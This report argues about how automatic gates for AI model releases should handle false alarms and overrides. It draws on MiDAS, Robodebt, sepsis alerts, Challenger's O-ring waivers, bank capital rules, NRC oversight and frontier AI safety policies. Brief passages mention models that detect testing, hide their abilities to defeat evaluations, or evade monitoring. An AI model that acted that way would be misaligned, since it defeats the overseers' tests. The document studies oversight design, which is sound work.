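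The study used the same AI judges to mark conversations before and after release, a limitation that better engineering would not remove. If the judges overlooked some kind of harm, both rates would be too low and the forecast could still look accurate.

A stronger study would need a separate measure of harm. Before each release, the developer would give an outside body the score, the threshold, the number of versions it had tried and a forecast of how often each type of harm would occur. For six months after the release, investigators who had not seen the score would count confirmed harms, such as deleted files or unauthorised payments. They would then check whether the forecast was closer to the count than two simpler predictions, the previous model's rate and an expert's guess. If it was not, the developer would have little reason to base release decisions on the score.

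Investigators would still not see what a blocked model would have done, so they could count the dangerous models the gate released but not the safe ones it blocked. If the possible harms were mild and reversible, the developer could check for wrongly blocked models by giving a few monitored users access to some that had narrowly failed. It could not responsibly do that with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

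Safeguards also distort the comparison. If a developer puts its strongest protections on the models with the worst scores, those models may cause the least harm, which would make a useful score look worthless. The investigators would have to count harmful attempts that the safeguards stopped as well as those that succeeded.

Within a few releases, such a study could justify an automatic block for common harms, but it could not justify one for catastrophes, because there would be too few of them to compare with the scores. A developer that wanted to use the score for catastrophes would have to argue that catastrophic risks resemble common ones.

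## What false alarms do to an automatic trigger

An automatic gate that relies on an imperfect score will block some safe models. Supporters of automatic blocking accept this because the gate also stops dangerous ones. Opponents think false alarms can ruin a gate because people stop trusting it. Experience in public agencies, hospitals and industrial plants suggests that which side is right depends largely on what happens after an alarm.

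### Who pays for a false alarm

A false alarm makes users wait for the new version, and if that version would have repaired a fault, they keep using the faulty one in the meantime. Staff spend time investigating safe models. In the earlier example, where 18 of 116 blocked models were dangerous, they would have to investigate more than six models for each dangerous one they found. The developer loses sales and may fall behind a competitor with less strict release rules.

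A false violation that doesn't stop the release costs less, but somebody still has to answer for a breach that never happened.

False alarms can also lead a company to weaken the gate. Suppose the gate catches 90% of dangerous models, and after a run of false alarms the company loosens the threshold until it catches only 60%. The gate now misses 40% of dangerous models instead of 10%. The cost rule treats each decision separately, so it leaves out the later misses that false alarms can cause.

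### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Around 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS. It could decide that a person had committed fraud, issue the finding and start collecting money without any human involvement. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* describes the process. When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. Either of these responses then led to a finding of intentional fraud:

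- The person did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper.
- The person chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information.

The form did not warn people that not replying would count as fraud. MiDAS also could not determine whether someone had intended to mislead the agency, although intent separates fraud from a mistake.

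The agency demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If the person still did not pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the ones people had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results. The last column is calculated from its percentages.

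| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Cases reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported a higher figure, 93%, from an earlier review of 22,427 cases.

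In most of the reversed cases, the agency decided that the person had received too much money but had not intended fraud. The software had often found a real overpayment and wrongly labeled it as fraud. A release gate could make a similar mistake if it treated skill at hacking exercises as proof that a model was too dangerous to release.

In other cases, there was no overpayment. Employers reported wages by the quarter, the agency averaged them across the weeks, and it later found that people had not earned those wages in the weeks when they claimed benefits. Averaging was a common cause of error even when staff were involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the agency's review of such cases, attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged quarterly wages.

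Investigators seem to have helped, since the agency reversed a much smaller share of the cases they handled. But those cases may have differed from the rest, and 44% is still a high error rate. One reason may be that, by the court's account, staff could decide a case using the same "logic trees", or fixed sequences of rules, as the software, so a faulty rule would often lead them to the same wrong answer.

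A consulting firm had advised the agency to let MiDAS recommend decisions and have an examiner review them. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how this could affect someone who had done nothing wrong. In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had misled nobody, and it then returned the money.

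The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017. The Supreme Court's decision also allowed people to seek damages from the state, which agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people had joined the lawsuit, so the settlement averages $6,250 each before any legal fees. For many, the money came about a decade after they were accused.

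Michigan also lost its automatic trigger because of false alarms. The state later passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### Robodebt and the burden of proof

In July 2016, Australia's welfare agency started using software to look for people who had earned more than they had reported. The scheme became known as Robodebt. In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, Meers, Durvasula and colleagues describe how it changed the agency's work. Staff had previously asked people for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from employers. They were supposed to average someone's annual income across the year only when every other method had failed.

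Under the new system, people had to find and enter their pay records themselves, sometimes for work they had done six years earlier. If they didn't, the software averaged their income. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

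The agency had been able to investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, but now it sent about 20,000 letters a week. The lawyer Joel Townsend explained in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* that the scheme in effect made welfare recipients prove they did not owe a debt. Some recipients never received the first letter because they had left the welfare system and the agency had an old address.

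The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese. The government distributed about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022. It will pay another A$475 million under a settlement that a court approved on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### How a model release differs

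An AI developer is in a much stronger position than a person who has lost a job. It knows about the gate, has often written the rules, holds the evidence, and employs people who can contest a bad result. Shifting the burden of proof was a serious fault in Robodebt because it was unfair to make people find old payslips that the agency could have got from their employers. But it is reasonable to make a company show that its own new product is safe, which is normal for drug companies and would be normal for AI developers.

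Failing to respond also has different consequences. A developer that provides no evidence keeps its model and existing business but can't release the new version yet, whereas MiDAS took money from people who might not have known that anyone had accused them.

When a fraud system misses a case, the state loses some money, but a miss by a release gate could, in the worst case, contribute to many deaths. That difference in harm justifies accepting a much higher share of false alarms from a release gate. A frontier developer also releases few enough models for its senior staff to examine every block, while Michigan's agency made tens of thousands of findings without that kind of review.

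The gate resembles MiDAS more closely when it records violations against employees. If the software opens a compliance violation in an engineer's name, and the violation lowers the engineer's bonus before anyone has checked it, the company has repeated the main fault of MiDAS on a small scale. The same could happen to a small firm that needs a large platform's approval and has nobody to call when the platform's software rejects its model.

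### Sepsis alerts and alarm fatigue

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, which makes medical records software, sells a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score and can alert staff when the score is high. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

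Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were right, although it raised an alert for 18% of patients. In a group of 1,000 stays with 70 sepsis cases, staff would receive alerts for about 180 patients. About 22 of those alerts would be right, and the model would miss nearly 50 cases.

Epic had reported better results, partly because it used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. A member of the research team did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical use, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model's results also varied widely at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites grades between 0.47 and 0.83, where 0.5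 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of the cases it could score. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, a clear improvement on the original version's 7% to 14%, but most alerts were still false.

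The 60% also leaves out some patients. The new model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

Many false alerts can cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly to alarms or start ignoring them, including the true ones. If staff ignored half of the first version's alerts at random, alerts would lead them to act on 11 of the 70 sepsis cases instead of 22, although they might notice others themselves. By the 2026 study's counts, a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The study didn't measure how staff responded, so it can't show how much fatigue the alerts caused.

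Hospitals can reduce the burden by silencing repeat alerts about the same patient for eight hours. This interrupts staff less often but, as Wong and colleagues point out, does not make the alerts more accurate.

Alarm fatigue is a smaller danger for major releases than for routine checks. A developer that releases five major models a year and has a 10% false-alarm rate would wrongly block one about every two years. If its engineers run 200 routine checks a week with a 5% false-alarm rate, they will get about ten false alarms a week and soon learn to expect them. The engineers can't ignore a hard block the way a nurse can ignore a message, but they can press whoever sets the threshold to loosen it.

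The new sepsis model also shows why a developer shouldn't borrow someone else's threshold without testing it. The score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

### Acting when two of three detectors agree

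Designers of automatic shutdown systems for nuclear reactors and chemical plants have to worry about needless shutdowns, which are expensive, as well as missed faults, which can kill people. A common solution is to install three detectors that measure the same thing, such as pressure, and shut the plant down only if at least two indicate danger.

Suppose each detector is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent. The vote is wrong if exactly two detectors are wrong, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are wrong, which has a probability of p³. Together these come to:

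3p² − 2p³

If p is 5%, the result is 0.725%. This applies to both false alarms and misses, which is the main advantage over using two detectors.

| Rule for shutting down | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One detector indicates danger | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two indicates danger | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Both of two indicate danger | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| At least two of three indicate danger | 0.7% | 0.7% |

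A developer could similarly block a model if it failed two of three tests for the same danger. Each test would have to be reasonably good on its own. The first sepsis model missed 67% of cases. A two-of-three vote among independent models with that miss rate would miss about 75%, more than a single model would.

The tests in a vote must also measure the same danger. A two-of-three vote across tests for biological weapons, hacking and fraud would hide a severe fault in one area, as an average does, so failing any one of those tests should be enough to trigger a response.

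The gain from voting shrinks quickly if the tests share a flaw. Suppose each test is wrong 5% of the time, but in 2% of cases the same flaw makes all three wrong, and the remaining errors are independent. The vote is then wrong about 2.3% of the time, more than three times as often as with fully independent errors. Adding more tests with the same flaw cannot bring the error rate below 2%. If all the errors were shared, the vote would be wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single test.

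AI tests can easily share a flaw, such as leaked answers, a judge that consistently misses the same kind of error, or a model that detects when it is being tested.

Plant designers can reduce this problem by using different kinds of detector, such as one for pressure and one for temperature. A developer could combine an automated benchmark, an attempt by experts to misuse the model, and a simulation built from ordinary conversations. These tests are less likely to fail for the same reason, though a model that hides its abilities well might still defeat all three. If one test's result differs from the other two, the developer also knows which results to look at more closely.

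### Which actions can be automatic

About 88% of the first sepsis model's alerts were false, and the agency reversed 85% of the computer-only MiDAS findings that it reviewed. But a false sepsis alert mainly takes up staff time and perhaps leads to an unnecessary test, while a false fraud finding could cost people their tax refunds and part of their wages. Whether false alarms are tolerable therefore depends on the action they trigger as well as the error rate.

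Automatic action is easiest to defend when it does little harm, is brief and reversible, and is quickly reviewed by a person. Quick review matters because most of the harm from a mistaken delay builds up over time. In the earlier example with 98 false alarms, holding each safe model for 60 days would cause 5,880 days of delay in total, while holding each for two days would cause 196. Faster reviews would cut the total delay by 97% without making the test any more accurate.

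Opening a violation usually meets these conditions, because it does little harm and the company can close the violation if the alarm was false. It becomes harmful if the violation immediately affects somebody's pay or counts as proof that the company broke the law.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended safeguards that would also suit automatic violations. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, and the government should publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. It also said the agency should not try to recover a disputed debt unless the law expressly allowed it. For a developer, this last safeguard would mean that a violation has no consequences for an employee until a person has confirmed it.

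Automatically delaying a release is reasonable if the delay is short, because most users can wait a few days and the developer can still release the same model if the alarm was false. A delay is harder to justify for an urgent security fix, because users remain exposed while they wait. The developer should therefore name a reviewer and set a deadline before the test. If the deadline passes without a decision, the developer could refer the decision to someone more senior and keep the release blocked if the danger is severe. Releasing the model automatically at the deadline would reward the developer for leaving the review unfinished.

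Cancelling a release automatically is much harder to justify. The developer may lose months of work and some of its customers, and it cannot fully recover them by reversing the decision later. People at OpenAI made that decision for GPT-6.1 Astra. An automatic hold would have given them time to consider it and left the decision to them.

Reversibility is also a reason not to release a model too readily. A false alarm about a downloadable model can delay its release by a few weeks, but the effects of missing a dangerous one may be permanent, so a longer automatic delay is easier to defend.

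False alarms are a problem even when a stop is reversible. Reactor operators can restart after a needless shutdown, but a plant that shut down every week would be useless. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe way to stop. A new model, however, can stay on a server while people investigate, which is a major advantage of putting an automatic stop before release.

### What a developer would have to publish

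People often use "false-alarm rate" to mean either the share of safe models that the gate blocks or the share of blocked models that turn out to be safe. Michigan's 85% is the second kind, because it describes the accusations that the agency reviewed. It doesn't show what share of honest claimants MiDAS accused.

Suppose a gate checks 200 versions of a model in a year and blocks 30. Investigators later find that 18 of the blocked versions were safe and seven were dangerous, but can't determine whether the other five were safe. Between 60% and 77% of the blocks were therefore false alarms. If all 170 versions that passed were safe, the gate blocked only about 10% to 12% of all safe versions. A critic could quote 77% and the developer 10% for the same gate.

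To let outsiders calculate both figures, a developer would have to publish:

- how many versions reached the gate, including those it never released
- the tests, the thresholds and any changes to them
- each version's scores, and whether the gate opened a violation or blocked it
- how investigators decided whether a version was safe enough to release, and what they found
- how many cases remained unresolved
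- how long each block lasted, and what the developer changed before any retest

The developer would also have to keep a copy of each blocked version. If engineers repair a model and it then passes, the pass doesn't show whether the original block was right. Investigators need to examine the version that failed, and should do so without knowing its score. They should also examine a random sample of the versions that passed, because an estimate of how many safe models were tested depends on how many dangerous ones passed.

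Some details, such as the exact questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge, could help an attacker. An outside body could check those privately while the developer published the totals. For catastrophic dangers, even a careful investigation may leave many cases unresolved, so a range may be all the developer can honestly report.

The 2026 sepsis study shows that this kind of reporting is possible for a commercial product. Wong and colleagues published their definition of sepsis, the threshold at each site, the share of cases the model caught and the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with a margin of error for each share. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. A hospital choosing between them can now look up how often each one raises a false alarm.

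## What happens when people can override the gate

When a hold ends in a human review, its strictness depends on the people who can lift it. Supporters of human judgement expect those people to correct bad scores, while supporters of hard blocks expect them to weaken a good rule by granting exceptions that each seem reasonable. NASA, US bank supervisors, US nuclear regulators and Google have all used gates with a written trigger and some way around it, and their experience supports parts of both views.

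### The Space Shuttle's launch constraint

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the second was meant as a backup.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA had known about weaknesses in the joint since 1977. By the end of 1982, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the second ring might not seal once pressure had opened the joint. Shuttle rules required a backup for such a part, so NASA needed a waiver. The commission reported that the programme's manager approved the change in the joint's status after a telephone call, without convening the board that normally controlled such requirements. NASA granted the waiver in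 March 1983, less than a week before the next flight.

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When rings came back from flights damaged, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. The acceptable erosion had gone from zero to 0.090 inches, with a margin of less than 6%.

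On a flight in April 1985, gas eroded 0.171 inches of one ring, nearly twice the supposed maximum. That ring never sealed, and the gas damaged the backup too. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint". Under Marshall's written definition, the constraint applied until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

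Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row. He testified that the constraint required his team to present the latest damage at the review before each flight and check that it was within past experience. On that reading, the constraint added an item to the review's agenda more than it restricted launches. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in the briefing documents for those reviews, and the two levels of management above Marshall apparently did not know about either.

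In December 1985, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem reports, although its engineers were still looking for a repair. Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who drafted the request, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to". On 23 January, five days before the launch, staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. Challenger therefore flew without any record of a waiver or a constraint.

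The constraint applied to the joint at the booster's nozzle, while Challenger's fatal leak was in a joint between two booster segments. That type of joint had also suffered damage but had no constraint of its own. If Mulloy had enforced the constraint, the Shuttle would have stayed on the ground, but because of the fault in the nozzle joint.

People had one more chance to stop the launch the evening before, when Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at Marshall challenged this advice. Thiokol's managers then met privately, one of them asked the vice president of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company reversed its advice. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's Shuttle office, decided not to refer the matter to the next level.

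The managers had looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. People can correct a poor score only if they look at the right evidence, and here a crude rule against launching below 53°F would have worked better than the managers' judgement.

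The Presidential Commission concluded that the waivers appeared to have come "at the expense of flight safety", and that no system had forced every level of management to consider them. But better communication might not have been enough. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought the history alone should have led to a repair before the next flight.

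### How an exception becomes the standard

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return made people more willing to take the same risk again. Six safe flights were weak evidence that the risk was low, since even if each had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, all six would have returned safely 53% of the time.

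In her sociological study *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Diane Vaughan (2015) argues instead that NASA's staff did not think they were gambling. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced them that it was safe to fly. Each time, they accepted slightly more erosion, until damage that would once have alarmed them seemed routine. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she says that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become acceptable to people inside an organisation.

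The two explanations call for different remedies. Penalties might deter a manager who knowingly gambles, but they do little to stop one who sincerely believes the risk is small. That manager needs someone else to compare the latest result with the original standard.

Vaughan's account fits the history of the erosion limits well, because NASA and Thiokol had calculations and tests for each step. It fits the secret launch constraint less well. According to Astronomy, her view is that NASA followed every prescribed procedure, but the Commission found that Marshall broke a requirement to report launch constraints to the next level of management. NASA seems to have had both a standard that drifted and a rule that people did not follow. It lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after what Vaughan regards as a similar process.

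An AI developer could drift in the same way without granting any waivers. Suppose its rule allows a new model to evade monitoring up to 30% more often than the previous model did. If the current model evades monitoring in 2% of tests and each new model reaches the limit, the sixth new model will evade it in nearly 10% of tests, even though every release obeyed the rule. A fixed limit of 3% would have blocked the second new model.

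### Capital levels for US banks

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, US supervisors often let insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, but many lost more money. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls too low. Capital is what would be left for the owners after the bank had paid its debts, so it also absorbs losses.

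The law, known as prompt corrective action, uses several measures of capital, and the table gives one for each level. "Risk-weighted" means that safer loans count for less.

| Level | Trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | Total capital below 8% of risk-weighted assets | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital and limits its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The supervisor imposes further measures, such as making the bank raise money or accept a merger |
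| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | The supervisor places the bank in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

The law permits an exception at the lowest level. A supervisor can choose another course if it documents why this would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits, agrees. The decision expires after at most 90 days unless the supervisor and the FDIC renew it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised after about nine months, it must go into receivership unless it meets strict conditions and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable. At Marshall, by contrast, Mulloy could waive his own constraint indefinitely.

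The law addressed delay better than measurement. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the law had worked during the financial crisis. It found that every bank that went through these steps and then failed still cost the deposit insurance fund money. Those losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as the losses from failed banks that had not gone through the steps.

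One reason is that capital falls only when a bank records its losses. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and $10 million in capital, and will eventually lose $12 million on the loans. If it has recorded only $3 million in losses so far, it reports $7 million of capital, or 7.2% of its assets. The bank is already insolvent, but it still exceeds the 5% of total assets required for the best-capitalised category.

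Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 showed a related weakness. The bank still counted as well capitalised when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, so the legal triggers had not forced its supervisors to act. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, but supervisors had not pressed it hard enough to fix the problems.

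This case supports both sides of the argument. The score responded too slowly, and people had better information. But nothing compelled them to act on it, so they acted slowly too. If an AI developer's only trigger were a count of harmful incidents, that trigger would have the same weakness as bank capital, because the count would rise only after the harm had begun.

### Coloured indicators at US nuclear plants

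Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the Reactor Oversight Process to decide how closely to supervise each plant. Plants report performance indicators, and the NRC colours each one green, white, yellow or red. One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. It turns white above three shutdowns, yellow above six and red above 25. Inspectors' findings get the same four colours based on their importance for safety.

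A table called the Action Matrix then sets the required response based on the combination of colours. An all-green plant receives the standard inspections. A white result leads to an extra inspection into what went wrong, and several white results or a yellow one can lead to a broader inspection. If performance worsens further, more senior officials get involved and the investigations widen. The NRC does not permit a plant in the last column to operate, because it considers the plant's performance unacceptable.

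The NRC can deviate from the table when the prescribed response does not suit the case. The agency's executive director for operations must approve each deviation, and the five commissioners are told. The NRC publishes the reasons and counts deviations in its annual review of the process. In the mid-2000s, it used deviations to give Salem and Hope Creek in New Jersey and Indian Point in New York more scrutiny than the table prescribed, because staff had concerns that the indicators did not capture.

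The indicators can miss a serious fault. Those at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had been green before workers found, in March 2002, that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held back the high-pressure coolant.

NRC staff had other reasons for concern, because similar reactors had developed cracks in the same area. They drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made that decision in large part to limit the cost to the owner.

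The order was separate from the Action Matrix, so Davis-Besse is not a case of someone overriding a bad colour. But it does show that discretion is riskier when officials use it to postpone inspections than when they use it to add them. A mistaken delay may leave a dangerous fault in place, while an unnecessary inspection mostly wastes time.

### Google's error budgets

Software teams at Google use a gate that stops releases after too many failures. Each team sets a reliability target for its service, and the failures that target allows are its error budget. A 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days or, if the team counts requests instead, 1,000 failed requests per million.

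Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) includes an example policy for enforcing the budget. If a service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service meets its target again. Security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems are exempt.

The policy also lists in advance when a team may keep developing new features, such as when a company-wide network fault caused the failures or the monitoring software counted errors that affected no users. If people disagree about the calculation or the response, the chief technology officer decides.

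This design gives developers a reason to care about reliability, because a careless release can use up the budget for their next one. It also makes a freeze easier to accept, because old failures drop out of the four-week window and a team that fixes its service knows it can release again. The document is a template, though, and can't show how often teams obey a freeze.

At Google, waiting eventually removes the reason for a delay, but this isn't true of a gate for dangerous AI capabilities. A model that can plan a cyberattack today will still be able to do so in four weeks. Only better safeguards or a different model can end the block, so the pressure to override it is likely to grow as the delay gets longer.

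### Changing the rule because of a rival

A developer that can change the gate's rule does not need to override it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 developers in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but all 12 had provisions for updating the policy. Updates are necessary because a rule written in 2023 may not suit the models of 2026. But an update can also remove a limit for all future models, and this would not count as an override.

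OpenAI may relax its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed.

The framework's stated reason is that a rival's release could raise the baseline risk, and OpenAI's safeguards could then prevent less of the total harm. For example, refusing to help criminals achieves little if they can already get the same help elsewhere.

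One criticism of the clause is that it lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could go down to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent this, because weaker safeguards at OpenAI would give criminals a second model to use. But OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

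If every developer followed the same clause faithfully, none could lower its safeguards first, so the standards would hold. The danger is a company without such a rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

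The clause is better than an ordinary exception in one respect, because OpenAI published it before any rival's release had tempted the company to use it. Outsiders know which conditions to check, but they cannot check much unless OpenAI also publishes its evidence that the risks have changed.

In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

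Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Whether this is right depends on how rivals respond. Suppose Anthropic's models add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add five. Pausing would remove Anthropic's two points, so it would increase the total risk only if it raised the rivals' contribution by more than two points, for instance because they hired Anthropic's researchers or faced less pressure to be careful. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers, so a company can easily believe the ones that suit it.

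Critics could also point out that competition was predictable. A pledge to pause is easy to keep when a company is far ahead, and it is needed most when rivals are close, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed points at which the company must stop, danger might increase gradually and never set off an alarm. This resembles Vaughan's account of NASA.

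Anthropic made the change openly and explained it, which NASA's managers did not do with their waivers. But Anthropic also stood to lose from a pause, and it made the decision to remove the pledge itself. An earlier change was more awkwardly timed. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, but outsiders can't tell how much the upcoming release influenced it.

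### Rules for governing the gate

These cases suggest several rules for overriding a gate or changing its threshold, but they support some much better than others.

| Rule | Support from the cases |
|---|---|
| Fix thresholds before seeing results | Strong: NASA raised the acceptable erosion as damage appeared |
| Let different people set and override the limit | Strong: Mulloy did both; bank law requires a second agency |
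| Require written reasons | Partial: banks and nuclear plants use them, but NASA had written reasons too |
| Give each override an expiry date | Partial: bank law limits renewals; NASA renewed its waiver six times |
| Publish a count of overrides | Weak: the NRC does it, but no comparison shows its effect |
| Limit retests | None from these four gates; the case for it is statistical |
| Allow appeals against false alarms | Partial: Google excludes miscounted errors; Michigan's fraud findings show the harm without quick review |

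**Fixing the threshold.** A developer should record the test, the scoring rule and the threshold before anyone runs the test. If it later finds a good reason to change the threshold, the new value should apply from the next model onwards. If the current model fails the original threshold, releasing it would need an override, with a named person responsible for it. A stricter threshold could reasonably apply to the current model too, since a developer has little reason to cheat by making release harder.

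Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, applies a similar idea to the study of gates. He proposes numerical and legal checks at each stage of development and sets in advance the criteria for judging them, so that nobody can adjust the thresholds afterwards to make the gates look effective. He has not yet tested the design on real releases.

The person who can override the gate should not manage the launch or report to the person who does. Under this rule, Mulloy could not have issued the O-ring waivers. A second signature helps only if the signer is independent and reads the evidence, as the failure of the Nimrod's outside adviser showed. The pressure Boeing employees reported during the approval of the 737 MAX is a reason to protect that person's job as well.

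**Reasons and expiry dates.** A written reason should include a prediction that could prove wrong. "The erosion is acceptable" is hard to test, whereas "erosion will not exceed 0.090 inches" was plainly false after April 1985. For an AI release, the person granting the override might predict that users will get past a safeguard fewer than ten times in the first month. If they get past it 30 times, the override should end and the developer should restrict the model.

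Each NASA waiver covered one flight, so it effectively expired after that flight. That did not help, because the same manager could renew it as often as he liked. Renewal needs to become harder with repeated use, for example by moving the decision up one level after every two waivers. Under that rule, the managers above Marshall would have had to sign the third waiver, in October 1985, and headquarters the fifth, in November, both before Challenger's last flight. Given how headquarters reacted to the August briefing, they might still have signed.

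A developer could allow one retest after a documented repair, and pool all results if the model hasn't changed. In an appeal, the product team claims that the test itself was faulty, and someone outside that team should decide by a fixed date. If the appeal succeeds, the developer should correct the test for every model, including those that passed, so that teams don't look for faults only in the tests they fail.

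These rules would slow some harmless releases, so the full set makes sense mainly for severe dangers. Routine gates could use a lighter process like Basel's amber zone, where a bank could explain a poor result before its supervisor decided on a penalty. It should also be easy for any senior safety employee to stop a release that the score would allow, as NRC officials could add inspections at an all-green plant, because a mistaken pause is usually much easier to reverse than a mistaken release.

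### A record that could settle the dispute

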